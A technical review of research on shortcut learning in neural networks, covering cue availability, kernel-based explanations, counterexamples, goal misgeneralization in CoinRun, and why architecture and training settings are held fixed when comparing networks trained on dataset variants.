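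Shortcut bias also depended on nonlinearity. Most networks apply an activation function to the values in each layer, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Without one, a network can only compute a linear function of its input, however many layers it has. Hermann and colleagues found little shortcut bias in such linear networks, but a single hidden layer with ReLU or another common activation function was enough to produce it.

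Ratios much smaller than 64 also had an effect in images. In a further experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and each object's colour encoded one cue. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, relied too much on the circle when the circle was four times the size of the square, even if the circle's colour was the less predictive cue. If area has the same effect in the coloured digits, it would help explain why Smith and colleagues expected colour to dominate, since the background fills most of the image.

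Availability is harder to establish in photographs, where nobody sets it directly. Hermann and colleagues used Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Networks relied on the background more than its predictivity could justify, and the researchers concluded that the background was more available than the bird. On its own, this explanation is nearly circular, because the background's availability is inferred from the same reliance it is meant to explain. The researchers got much stronger evidence by changing the images in ways that ought to make the background less available. Accuracy on birds against the wrong background rose when they enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or turned the background grey.

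### The kernel account

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, offer a mathematical explanation of why a network learns some cues faster than others. NTK stands for neural tangent kernel, a measure of how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output for another. For inputs $x$ and $x'$ it is

$$k(x, x') = \left\langle \nabla_\theta f(x),\, \nabla_\theta f(x') \right\rangle$$

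where $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ lists how the output for $x$ responds to a small change in each weight. If two images share a background, a step that raises the output for one will tend to raise it for the other as well. The kernel normally changes during training, but in an infinitely wide network it stays constant, which makes the course of training possible to calculate.

The first step of the argument is about speed. The kernel values for all pairs of training examples form a matrix. Its eigenvectors $v_i$ are patterns of outputs across the training set, such as $+1$ for every red image and $-1$ for every blue one, and the network learns each pattern independently. With squared-error loss and a learning rate $\eta$, the error that remains along pattern $v_i$ after time $t$ is

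$$e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

times the initial error, where $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue of the pattern. If one eigenvalue is ten times another, 63% of the error along the slower pattern remains when the error along the faster one has fallen to 1%.

Next, Lim and colleagues work out which patterns have large eigenvalues. They assume a linear network, whose kernel is simply proportional to the inner product $\langle x, x' \rangle$, and data that form Gaussian clusters. Cluster $j$ contains a share $\pi_j$ of the examples and has mean $\mu_j$ and variance $\sigma_j^2$. Most examples belong to clusters in which the shortcut gives the right label, and a few belong to clusters of exceptions. The eigenvalues are then

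$$\lambda_i = \sum_j \pi_j \sigma_j^2 + a_i$$

where $a_i$ is an eigenvalue of the matrix $\sum_j \pi_j \mu_j \mu_j^\top$. Common clusters contribute most to this matrix, so directions that line up with them get the largest eigenvalues and the network learns them first.

Learning a shortcut first would do little harm if the other cue caught up. The last step is to calculate how much influence each direction keeps once training has converged. If the cluster means are at right angles to each other, the weight on the direction of cluster $j$ has the size

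$$|w_j| = \frac{\pi_j \|\mu_j\|}{\sum_i \pi_i \sigma_i^2 + \pi_j \|\mu_j\|^2}$$

Suppose two shortcut clusters each hold 47.5% of the data, two clusters of exceptions each hold 2.5%, and all the means have length 1. With a variance of 0.1, the weights are 0.83 for the shortcut clusters and 0.20 for the exceptions. With a variance of 0.001, they are about 1.00 and 0.96. Rarity matters only when the examples in a cluster are scattered, because the network can fit tight clusters of exceptions almost exactly, however few examples they contain.

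Lim and colleagues saw the same effect when they trained a small ReLU network on four clusters of points in a plane. The boundary between the classes tilted towards the larger clusters when the variance was high but not when it was very low.

An older explanation is that networks learn shortcuts because the usual classification loss keeps pushing examples further from the decision boundary. A known remedy is to penalise large outputs. Lim and colleagues prove that in the linear case, as this penalty becomes very strong, the balance between directions approaches the one that squared-error loss produces, a balance that still favours the shortcut.

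Hermann and colleagues also used the kernel and proved that availability creates no bias in linear networks. This result is compatible with Lim and colleagues' account of shortcuts in linear networks because Hermann and colleagues changed the scale of a cue, while Lim and colleagues changed how many examples follow it. Hermann and colleagues also assumed very small variance within clusters, and in that case the formula above implies that the share of examples has no effect either.

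For ReLU networks, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate rule that the network is more sensitive to the cue with the larger product of amplification and $\mu_i$. By that rule, a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 needs about 1.24 times the amplification of a core cue with a predictivity of 0.9 to influence the network more. The derivation assumes an infinitely wide two-layer network and a simplified kernel, so the exact threshold may not hold for real networks.

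To apply the idea to trained networks, Lim and colleagues define the availability of a labelling $g$ as its alignment with the leading eigenvectors:

$$A(g) = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}} \left\langle v_i, \frac{g}{\|g\|} \right\rangle^2$$

When the shortcut was a small patch in the corner of MNIST images, its availability rose as the patch grew from one pixel to 7 × 7. In a ResNet-18 trained on Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities, the shortcut labels had higher availability than the true labels. But the researchers had chosen those shortcut labels to match the network's behaviour, by inspecting its predictions on test images, which makes the kernel's agreement with them less surprising.

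Real networks are neither linear nor infinitely wide, and their kernels change as they learn. Lim and colleagues also restrict their argument to clusters whose means have similar lengths. A longer mean raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight, so the cue a network learns faster may not end up with the larger weight. This limits what the account can explain about the Correlated digits. They contain no exceptions, so the network cannot be relying on colour because exceptions are rare.

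### When training moves away from a shortcut

The dominant cue can change during a single training run. In a game-theoretic analysis using two-class coloured MNIST, Li and colleagues found that the network learned colour quickly and that the digit became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images increased the shortcut bias, even though the noise carried no information about the label. This fits the kernel account, in which more scatter reduces the influence of rare examples.

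One theory treats the training examples as players in a game. Each example pushes the weights towards either the shortcut or the core cue, and its payoff depends on how well its push agrees with the average. The theory implies that computing each update from the whole dataset favours the shortcut in the long run, while small random batches favour the core cue. The proof assumes that the network already contains a separate subnetwork for each cue. This assumption is strong because in most networks all cues pass through the same early layers.

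Truong and Truong attribute the change to weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. If the shortcut solution needs larger weights than the intended one, weight decay should gradually push the network from the former to the latter. Their theory gives the number of steps, up to a constant factor, as

$$T \approx \frac{1}{\eta \delta} \log \frac{V_{\text{sc}}}{V_{\text{st}}}$$

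Here $\delta$ is the strength of the weight decay, and $V_{\text{sc}}$ and $V_{\text{st}}$ are the sums of squared weights in the shortcut and intended solutions. With very weak decay, the network should keep the shortcut throughout training. With very strong decay, it should learn neither solution.

The evidence is mixed. On the photographs with coloured borders, where the border matched the class 95% of the time, a small convolutional network scored 58–69% on borderless images with weak decay, 55–58% with intermediate decay and 26–44% with strong decay. It did best with weak decay, where the shortcut should persist according to the theory. A standard ResNet-18 came closer to the prediction, scoring 73.9%, 78.1% and 74.7% as decay increased. Doubling the decay should also have halved the delay, but it did not on these photographs. On Waterbirds, accuracy for the worst-performing group stayed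 between about 7 and 9% at every decay strength.

The argument is also inconsistent. The theory requires the shortcut solution to have larger weights, but its explanation of why training reaches the shortcut first relies partly on that solution having smaller weights. I would not use the formula to predict when a network will drop a shortcut. But the experiments show that weight decay affects how well a network performs without the shortcut, so weight decay has to be the same for all networks when comparing dataset variants.

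### How many counterexamples change the outcome

A counterexample is a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong label. In Bahng and colleagues' coloured digits, a few hundred counterexamples among 60,000 images were enough to make the network rely mostly on shape rather than colour.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test with language in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They built 20 tasks in which a network sorts sentences into two classes. Each task pairs a grammatical cue with a superficial one. In one task, the training sentences in the first class have a main verb ending in "-ing" and contain the word "the", while those in the second class have neither, so the network can fit the training data with either cue. Each test sentence has only one of the two cues, and the network's score runs from $-1$, for following the superficial cue, to $+1$, for following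 the grammatical one.

The researchers pretrained twelve versions of RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT, each on between one million and one billion words of ordinary text. They also used the public version, which had been pretrained on about 30 billion words. They then trained each network on the tasks, replacing 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the examples with counterexamples to the superficial rule. Each task had about 10,000 training sentences, so these percentages correspond to about 0, 10, 30 or 100 counterexamples.

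| Words of pretraining | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical cue took over |
|---|---|
| 1 million | switch still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | partly switched at 0% |

Warstadt and colleagues also trained the networks on unambiguous versions of the tasks. Most networks could learn the grammatical cues from these, even after little pretraining, though two of the cues required around 100 million words of it. So a network could be able to learn one cue and still rely on another. More pretraining seems to have made networks more likely to rely on the grammatical cues, but the researchers also allowed smaller networks when pretraining on less text, so the amount of text may not be the only reason.

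The networks also favoured some superficial cues over others. They relied strongly on whether a sentence was capitalised like a title, but had little tendency to use its length. When the alternative was a rule about irregular past-tense verbs, the public RoBERTa needed ten counterexamples to stop relying on capitalisation, while networks pretrained on 100 million or one billion words needed 100.

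Langosco and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In the original levels the coin is always at the far right, so moving right and going to the coin earn the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels (about 2,000 of the usual 100,000) greatly reduced this failure, and higher percentages reduced it further.

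An agent that ignores the coin may still run into it, so the raw success rate can mislead. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, reports that an ordinary trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a program that cycled at random through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from avoiding monsters and obstacles. To account for accidental contact, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Even agents trained with the coin always at the end got the real coin somewhat more often than that, so they may not have ignored it completely.

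In the original levels, the agent might also have learned either to move right or to go to the wall at the end, an ambiguity unrelated to the coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different cue from the part that chooses actions, even though the two were trained together on the same levels.

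Counterexamples do not have to cover every situation the agent will meet. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level. The resulting agent could find coins anywhere in the level.

Counterexamples helped less in a maze task. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner of the maze. Agents trained with larger regions did better when tested with cheese anywhere in the maze, but they kept using location until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that going to the corner still brought an agent close to the cheese, so it lost little reward by following the wrong rule. In digit classification, by contrast, a wrong answer adds to the loss no matter how close it is to the right one. The effect of counterexamples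 therefore depends on how much the network loses by following the shortcut on them, as well as on their share of the training data.

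## Why the architecture is held fixed

An experimenter who wants one network that relies on colour and another that relies on shape could vary the architecture instead of the data. This might work if, when trained on the same images, one architecture tends to learn colour and the other shape. Smith and colleagues considered changing the architecture but decided against it, because they then "can't perform a one-to-one model comparison".

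Architectures differ in which cues they tend to learn, regardless of the dataset, and a layer in one architecture has no agreed counterpart in another. So if two networks differ in both their architecture and the cue they use, researchers cannot attribute a difference between them to the cue alone.

### Architectures favour different cues

Deeper networks had a stronger shortcut bias in synthetic data, but depth is only one part of an architecture. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) compared multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), convolutional networks and vision transformers. In an MLP, every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and learn how to combine information from them.

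The researchers added a 4 × 4 pixel white square to each training image, in a position that depended on the class. They did this for handwritten digits, clothing, house numbers and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They then measured how much accuracy fell on test images without the square. It fell most for the vision transformers, less for the MLPs and least for the convolutional networks.

This order may be specific to tasks like stars-and-moons, where the cue is based on position and so is harder for a convolutional network to use. The main text also mentions no repeated runs or attempt to match the networks in size, so some of the differences could come from the particular networks chosen.

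In a follow-up, *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) used shortcuts based on both position and brightness. Vision transformers without positional encodings, the signals that indicate where each patch came from, made almost no use of the images' real content. These networks have little information about position, so they presumably used brightness.

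The order of the architectures is different again when texture is the shortcut. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on drawn shapes whose texture usually matched the label. On cue-conflict images, a convolutional network followed texture 88% of the time and a vision transformer 94%. But on handwritten digits with textured strokes, a convolutional network followed texture 90% of the time and a network based on attention, the mechanism that transformers use, 40%.

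These results support the claim that architecture affects cue reliance, but they do not support any general ranking of architectures. An experimenter therefore cannot measure an architecture's bias once and subtract it from later results.

### Splitting a difference between data and architecture

An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that a score from 0 to 1 measures how much a network relies on colour, and that two architectures, A and B, get the following scores after training on data that favour colour or shape:

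| Architecture | Colour-favouring data | Shape-favouring data | Effect of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

An experimenter trains A on the colour data and B on the shape data, and finds a gap of $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. How much of this gap is due to the data? Write $r(a, d)$ for the score of architecture $a$ on data $d$, with $c$ for colour and $s$ for shape. If we change the data first and then the architecture, the gap splits into

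$$[r(A,c) - r(A,s)] + [r(A,s) - r(B,s)] = 0.7 - 0.3$$

If we change the architecture first, it splits into

$$[r(A,c) - r(B,c)] + [r(B,c) - r(B,s)] = 0.2 + 0.2$$

The data's share is 0.7 in one case and 0.2 in the other. Both calculations are correct, and the problem gives no reason to prefer either order. Averaging the two shares gives 0.45, which is not the effect of the data in either architecture.

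The answer depends on the order because the data have a larger effect in A than in B, a difference statisticians call an interaction. Without an interaction, the order would not matter, but the experimenter would still need to know how much the architecture contributed. An experimenter who has trained only two networks has just the 0.9 and the 0.5. Training a second network of either architecture on the other dataset would show the data's effect in that architecture and make the comparison between architectures unnecessary.

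Park and colleagues trained networks on textured digits, varying how often texture matched the label early in training, and then trained them for one more epoch (one pass through the data) on the target data. Raising the early match rate from 25% to 100% increased the share of conflict images classified by texture from 0.135 to 0.901 in the convolutional network, and from 0.018 to 0.401 in the attention-based one. The gap between the convolutional network at 100% and the attention-based one at 25% is 0.883. The change in data accounts for 0.766 of that gap if measured in the convolutional network, but only 0.383 if measured in the attention-based one.

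A comparison across architectures can also hide an effect completely. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained four architectures on ImageNet with either random crops, which often cut off part of an object's outline, or centre crops. They tested the networks on images with conflicting shape and texture, and calculated what percentage of the images classified by either cue were classified by shape.

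| Architecture | Random crops | Centre crops | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 28.2% | 37.5% | 9.3 |
| VGG16 | 11.2% | 15.8% | 4.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.5% | 28.4% | 8.9 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 23.1% | 27.9% | 4.8 |

The results for AlexNet with random crops and ResNet-50 with centre crops differ by only 0.2 percentage points. Someone who trained only those two networks might conclude that cropping has no effect, although it changed the result by about nine points in each architecture.

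### Layers without counterparts

Many methods for comparing networks use their activations, so a researcher must choose where in each network to measure them. If a Colour network and a Digit network are both ResNet-18s, the values that enter the third block of layers form an array of the same size in each. The researcher can compare the two networks there and at every other corresponding point.

The layers of ResNet-18 have no obvious counterparts in VGG19, an older convolutional network. At the early points where Smith and colleagues examined them, both networks had 64 maps of activations, but each map had 7 × 7 values in ResNet-18 and 32 × 32 in VGG19, about 21 times as many. Unlike VGG19, ResNet-18 also has skip connections, which carry values past some of its layers. One could pair layers by map size, number of preceding layers or relative depth, and these rules could give different pairs.

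Researchers can compare networks with different architectures, but a low similarity score could be due to either the cue or the architecture. One method is stitching, which joins part of one network to part of another through a small trained layer. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) extended it to layers of different shapes. Other measures compare how two layers arrange the same set of images, so they do not need equal shapes either.

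The score also depends on how flexible a mapping the method allows between the two sets of activations. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) shows that two representations can look different under a restricted mapping and equivalent under a more flexible one. When architectures differ, the mapping may also have to convert between arrays of different sizes, so its form can vary from pair to pair. If all the networks share one architecture, a researcher can use the same type of mapping for every pair at a given layer.

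However, a shared architecture only guarantees that layers correspond in position. The tenth unit of a layer may not respond to the same thing in two networks with different seeds, and even whole layers may not play the same role. Hernandez and colleagues found that they could often feed the output of a late layer in one small ResNet into a much earlier layer of another, and the combined network still had high accuracy.

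Fixing the architecture also helps Smith and colleagues test whether stitching can distinguish networks that solve the same task in different ways. They treat each of their networks as a possible result of training on the Correlated digits, which they can do because the networks all have the same set of adjustable weights. This includes the Digit networks, even if ordinary training on Correlated would be unlikely to reach their weights.

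### Whether data or architecture matters more

Holding the architecture fixed might be unnecessary if the training data had far more influence. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested this by checking whether networks make mistakes on the same images, since two networks with equal accuracy may fail on entirely different ones.

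Their measure, called error consistency, starts with the share $o$ of images on which both networks are right or both are wrong. Some agreement would occur by chance. If the networks have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

$$e = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Error consistency is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could be:

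$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

Error consistency is 1 if two networks fail on exactly the same images and 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance. Two networks that are each 95% accurate would agree on 90.5% of images by chance, so an observed agreement of 95% gives a value of only 0.47.

Geirhos and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with two other networks. The first, VGG-16, has a different architecture but was also trained on ImageNet. The second was a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet, in which the photographs are repainted in various styles so that texture no longer indicates the class. The table gives each network's error consistency with the ordinary ResNet-50 on five kinds of altered images.

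| Test images | Different architecture, same data | Same architecture, different data |
|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Stylised photographs | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Edges only | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Silhouettes | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Conflicting shape and texture | 0.59 | 0.27 |

Changing the training data made the errors less alike than changing the architecture did. The difference was clear on four of the five test sets. On the fifth, which had only 160 silhouettes, it was small and could easily be due to chance. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that flexible networks trained on the same data make similar errors because they learn the same shortcuts.

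This explanation implies that a very restricted architecture should behave differently, because it may be unable to learn those shortcuts. One test used BagNet-9, which bases its answer on small patches of the image and ignores how they are arranged. On sketches, its error consistency with ResNet-50 was 0.31, compared with 0.67 for a vision transformer. The evidence is weaker for images with conflicting shape and texture, where the figures were 0.44 and 0.48.

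One problem with the comparison is that error consistency cannot be high when two networks differ greatly in accuracy. If one network were right on 90% of images and the other on 40%, they could both be right or both be wrong on at most half of the images, and their error consistency could not exceed 0.14. A network trained on stylised photographs has a large advantage on stylised test images, so the 0.09 may mostly reflect a gap in accuracy. Changes to data and changes to architecture also have no common scale. Stylising every photograph changes the data drastically, whereas VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are both convolutional networks.

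The results therefore suggest that data can matter more than architecture, but architecture still has to be taken into account. An analysis of all 52 networks in the study found that the effect of a larger training set on accuracy depended on whether the network was convolutional or a transformer (p = 0.017). With this kind of interaction, the gap in the invented example cannot be divided into one part due to data and another due to architecture.

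### What else has to stay the same

Two networks with the same architecture can still differ in how they were trained. Smith and colleagues trained all their ResNet-18s with the same settings: four epochs, batches of 128 images, a learning rate of 0.1, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 0.0001. They averaged the main accuracy results over five random initialisations.

A shared training recipe matters because the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, can change how much a network relies on a shortcut. Suhail and Sethi found that higher learning rates made all three types of network rely more on the white square. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that higher rates reduced reliance on shortcuts in coloured digits and several other datasets.

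The two results may be compatible, because the datasets of Barsbey and colleagues contained exceptions to the shortcut and those of Suhail and Sethi did not. Barsbey and colleagues propose that a network first learns the shortcut and so gets the exceptions wrong. A high learning rate makes the network's outputs grow quickly, so these wrong answers become very confident. The usual classification loss penalises confident errors heavily, so the exceptions start to dominate the updates and push the network away from the shortcut.

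A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a network in a two-class task follows the shortcut on every example and scores its chosen class $m$ higher than the other. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ when the shortcut is right and $\ln(1+e^{m})$ when it is wrong. If 2.5% of the examples are exceptions, they contribute about 10% of the total loss at $m = 1$ but 95% at $m = 5$. If there are no exceptions, the loss does not correct the network's reliance on the shortcut, however confident the network becomes.

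The same learning rate could have opposite effects on two dataset variants, for instance if only one contains exceptions. Using the same rate for both is still the right choice, since otherwise both the data and the learning rate would differ. But the result then applies only to that rate, and a more general conclusion requires repeating the comparison at other rates.

Augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images such as cropping or blurring, can have an even larger effect. Hermann and colleagues raised the share of shape-based answers in ResNet-50 from 19.5% to 55.2% by distorting colours, adding blur and noise, and using less extreme crops. Training for three times as long raised it to 62.2%. Augmentation changes the data, so it could undo the design of a dataset variant. For example, strong colour distortion would make colour a poor cue in the Colour variant.

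The order of the training data matters too. Park and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs overlaid with textures that matched the class at the chance rate of 10%. On conflict images, the networks chose the texture's class 6.8% of the time on average. After one epoch on data in which texture was a strong shortcut, this rose to 82.7%, and after 48 epochs it was 100%. If experimenters train a network further on the target task before comparing it with others, they may erase the difference they meant to create.

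### When one dataset is harder than another

Dataset variants differ in difficulty as well as in the cue. Recognising ten colours is easier than recognising handwritten digits. Even with the architecture fixed, a difference between a Colour network and a Digit network might therefore come from how well each learned its task.

Smith and colleagues had this problem with photographs when they could not successfully stitch a ResNet-50 trained on Stylized ImageNet into one trained on ordinary ImageNet. The stylised network's top five answers included the right class for only 79% of its own test images, compared with 93% for the ordinary network. Smith and colleagues suggest that this gap in accuracy, rather than the difference between shape and texture, may explain the failure.

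One remedy is to compare networks that perform equally well. Park and colleagues did this with classifiers trained on the fixed activations of an existing vision transformer, so everything before the last step was identical. In the first condition, the texture matched the class half the time. In the second, it always matched, but the images were degraded. On test images with the same link between texture and class as in training, accuracy was 89.4% in the first condition and 89.1% in the second. On conflict images, the classifiers chose the texture's class 8.9% of the time in the first condition and 85.1% in the second.

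A difference that large cannot be a side effect of unequal accuracy, but it could still partly reflect difficulty, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy on tasks that are not equally hard. As a further check, some Digit networks could be stopped early in training, so that they share a cue with the fully trained Digit networks but differ in accuracy. If a measure separates these two groups as strongly as it separates Digit from Colour, it may reflect accuracy instead of the cue.

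### Repeating the design in other architectures

A result from ResNet-18 may not hold for a transformer, and training more ResNet-18s would not reveal this. An experimenter can check by repeating the whole design in each architecture and comparing only networks of the same architecture. In the invented example, this would give an effect of 0.7 in A and 0.2 in B, so the experimenter could report that the data had an effect in the same direction in both, but a much larger one in A.

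Four dataset variants, three architectures and five seeds already require 60 networks, so researchers often run a smaller version. Smith and colleagues did this with VGG19 and a small network similar to LeNet, an early convolutional design. In ResNet-18, they could stitch a colour-based network into a digit-based one at all five points tested. In VGG19, most combinations worked. With the small architecture, the stitched network reached about 98% and 97% accuracy at two points, compared with 88% for the receiving network alone, but only 77% at the other two.

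Such joins are also possible in the small network, which has a different architecture. However, the receiving network there had learned from greyscale digits, while the one in the main ResNet-18 experiment was a Digit network. The lower scores at two points could therefore come from the change in data as well as the change in architecture.

Park and colleagues repeated their manipulation in several architectures. Within most of the networks they tested, a more reliable texture cue led to more reliance on texture. They rightly limit their conclusion to this effect within networks and warn against using the results to rank architectures.

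Repeating the design also lets each architecture have its own training settings, provided those settings stay the same across the dataset variants. This is useful because a learning rate that works well for one architecture may work badly for another. For one set of VGG19 experiments, Smith and colleagues trained for 50 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01, compared with four epochs at 0.1 for ResNet-18.

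## Checking that every network still solves the target task

Comparing networks trained on different variants makes sense only if they are all good at the same task. To check this, an experimenter chooses a minimum accuracy $\tau$ in advance and scores every network on the target test set. Let $f_{v,s}$ be the network trained on variant $v$ with seed $s$, and let $A_T$ be accuracy on the target test set. The condition is

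$$A_T(f_{v,s}) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every variant } v \text{ and every seed } s$$

All the networks are tested on the same images with the same labels. High accuracy on held-out data from a network's own training-data variant does not show that the network solves the target task. Nor does a high average over seeds show that every network solves it, since the average can include a failed run.

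### Competence as a rival explanation

If two networks score 97.8% and 68.6%, their error consistency cannot exceed about 0.09, whichever cues they use. If one had learned shape and the other colour, an experimenter might attribute the low figure to the difference in cues, even though two shape networks would give the same result if one had learned its task badly.

The condition also matters for the claim that each network is a possible solution to the target task. A network that gets a third of the target images wrong has a high loss on them, so training on the target data would quickly change its weights. This makes it hard to argue that such training could have ended with those weights.

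Some designs do not require every network to still solve the target task. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built *ReSi*, a benchmark for measures of how similar two networks' internal activations are. For one test, they put a coloured dot on each training photograph and varied how often the colour matched the class. They then scored the networks on photographs with randomly coloured dots and kept only the groups whose accuracies were clearly separate. This is a sensible check that the dots had an effect, because random dots mislead a network that relies on them. But the benchmark compares activations on those same photographs, where the groups differ in accuracy as well as in how often colour matched class during training, so a measure that reflected only accuracy could separate them.

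Another test in the benchmark provides some evidence on whether similarity measures behave like this. Klabunde and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in seed and checked whether pairs with a larger gap in accuracy also had less similar activations. For ResNet-18 on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, the correlation was statistically significant for only three of the 24 measures, and the highest was a weak 0.36. However, networks that differ only in seed usually have similar accuracies, so this test provides little evidence about gaps of 20 or 30 points.

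### The scores of the coloured-digit networks

Smith and colleagues report in the main text of their paper that all their networks scored over 98% on the Correlated test set. An appendix gives the averages for ResNet-18 over five initialisations. The last column below converts these averages into errors per 10,000 images.

| Trained on | Accuracy on Correlated | Errors per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated | 99.9% | about 10 |
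| Digit | 97.8% | about 220 |
| Colour | 100.0% | fewer than 5 |
| Colour-Only | 68.6% | about 3,140 |

The Digit networks average just under 98%. Two individual Digit networks in the appendix scored 98.5% and 97.8%, so some would pass a 98% threshold and others would not. The shortfall is too small to matter much. The Digit networks made about 22 times as many errors as the Correlated ones, which may matter more and is easy to overlook when both scores are close to 100%.

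The Colour-Only networks fail because they were never trained to ignore white strokes. A network that used only a corner pixel would still score 100%, so at least some of the five networks must have used other parts of the image.

A second table in the same paper seems to contradict this, since it gives 100% for Colour-Only networks with the VGG19 architecture. According to the table's title, all the networks were scored on the same test dataset, but according to the caption of the matching plot, each was scored on its own test dataset. The caption is more plausible, because plain coloured squares are an easy test for a network trained on them. If the caption is right, the 100% does not show that the VGG19 networks can handle coloured digits.

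Several of the paper's comparisons involve Colour-Only networks, and the low score affects them differently. In each comparison, Smith and colleagues stitch the first layers of one network, the sender, to the last layers of another, the receiver. They count the combination as compatible if it is at least as accurate as the receiver alone. Their main comparison joins Correlated, Digit and Colour networks to a Digit receiver. It includes no Colour-Only networks, and all its networks score close to or above 98%.

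They also joined Colour-Only senders to the Digit receiver and tested the combination on the Correlated images. With the join before the first residual block, it scored 99.9%. This is evidence about whether a sender needs to have learned shapes, but it doesn't compare two good solutions, because the complete Colour-Only network is not a good solution to the target task.

The low score is a bigger problem when Colour-Only is the receiver. A Digit sender raised its accuracy from 68.6% to 98.5%, but a combination that scored only 70% would also have counted as compatible. Smith and colleagues argue from the two results that stitching cannot rank networks by quality, since each network appears to be better than the other. The result with Colour-Only as the receiver depends on a network that fails the target task. But they also found that joining a Digit network to itself raised its accuracy from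 97.8% to 99.5%, which supports their argument because a network cannot be better than itself.

In a further experiment, Smith and colleagues joined Colour-Only senders to greyscale receivers, and both trained and tested the joining layer on plain coloured squares. They did not use the target test set. They say they left the usual setting deliberately, so that no information about shape could reach the receiver. They compared the result with the receiver's 99.0% on ordinary greyscale digits.

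This choice of baseline matters when two networks have no task in common. One of Smith and colleagues' receivers had learned to identify ten bird species from recordings. It got 6.6% right on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, below the 10% expected from guessing. Against that baseline, every combination with an ImageNet sender would count as compatible, even the one that scored 15.4%. Smith and colleagues instead required the combination to match the receiver's 78.0% on birdsong, and only one of the six joining points did.

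### A network's own test set and the target test set

Experimenters usually score a network on held-out data from the variant it was trained on, which can be very misleading about its accuracy on the target task. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) includes full cross-evaluation tables with each network's score on every variant.

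They made the variants with the discrete cosine transform, which expresses an image as a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies correspond to gradual changes across the image and high frequencies to fine detail. For the flipped variant, they swapped the low and high frequencies and turned the result back into an image. For the high-pass variant of MNIST, they removed the lowest frequencies.

| Trained on | Architecture | Tested on MNIST | Tested on flipped | Tested on high-pass |
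|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 99.35% | 18.73% | 44.09% |
| MNIST | ResNet-18 | 99.53% | 11.88% | 15.73% |
| Flipped | LeNet | 10.52% | 99.34% | 9.87% |
| Flipped | ResNet-18 | 16.59% | 99.52% | 11.23% |
| High-pass | LeNet | 96.35% | 42.36% | 98.65% |
| High-pass | ResNet-18 | 88.38% | 21.48% | 98.71% |

Every network scored at least 98.65% on its own variant. The LeNet trained on MNIST scored 99.35% there but only 18.73% on the flipped digits. Flipping destroys no information, since swapping the frequencies again restores the original image, and a LeNet trained on flipped digits scored 99.34% on them. The flipped digits are therefore about as easy to learn as the ordinary ones, but a network trained on one kind classifies the other poorly.

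If ordinary MNIST were the target, the flipped networks would clearly fail. At a threshold of 95%, the high-pass LeNet would pass but the high-pass ResNet-18 would not, although ResNet-18 did slightly better on the high-pass variant. An experimenter therefore has to check each architecture separately. Chance may account for some of the eight-point gap between the two high-pass networks, since the table gives one figure per combination and no spread over seeds.

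The results for CIFAR-10 depend strongly on the direction of the test. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues made a low-pass variant of the dataset, whose images keep only the lower frequencies and so look blurred.

| Architecture | Trained on original, tested on original | Trained on original, tested on low-pass | Trained on low-pass, tested on original | Trained on low-pass, tested on low-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
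| VGG-19 | 89.39% | 61.40% | 85.16% | 84.81% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.05% | 46.99% | 85.47% | 84.77% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.03% | 27.45% | 89.67% | 88.51% |

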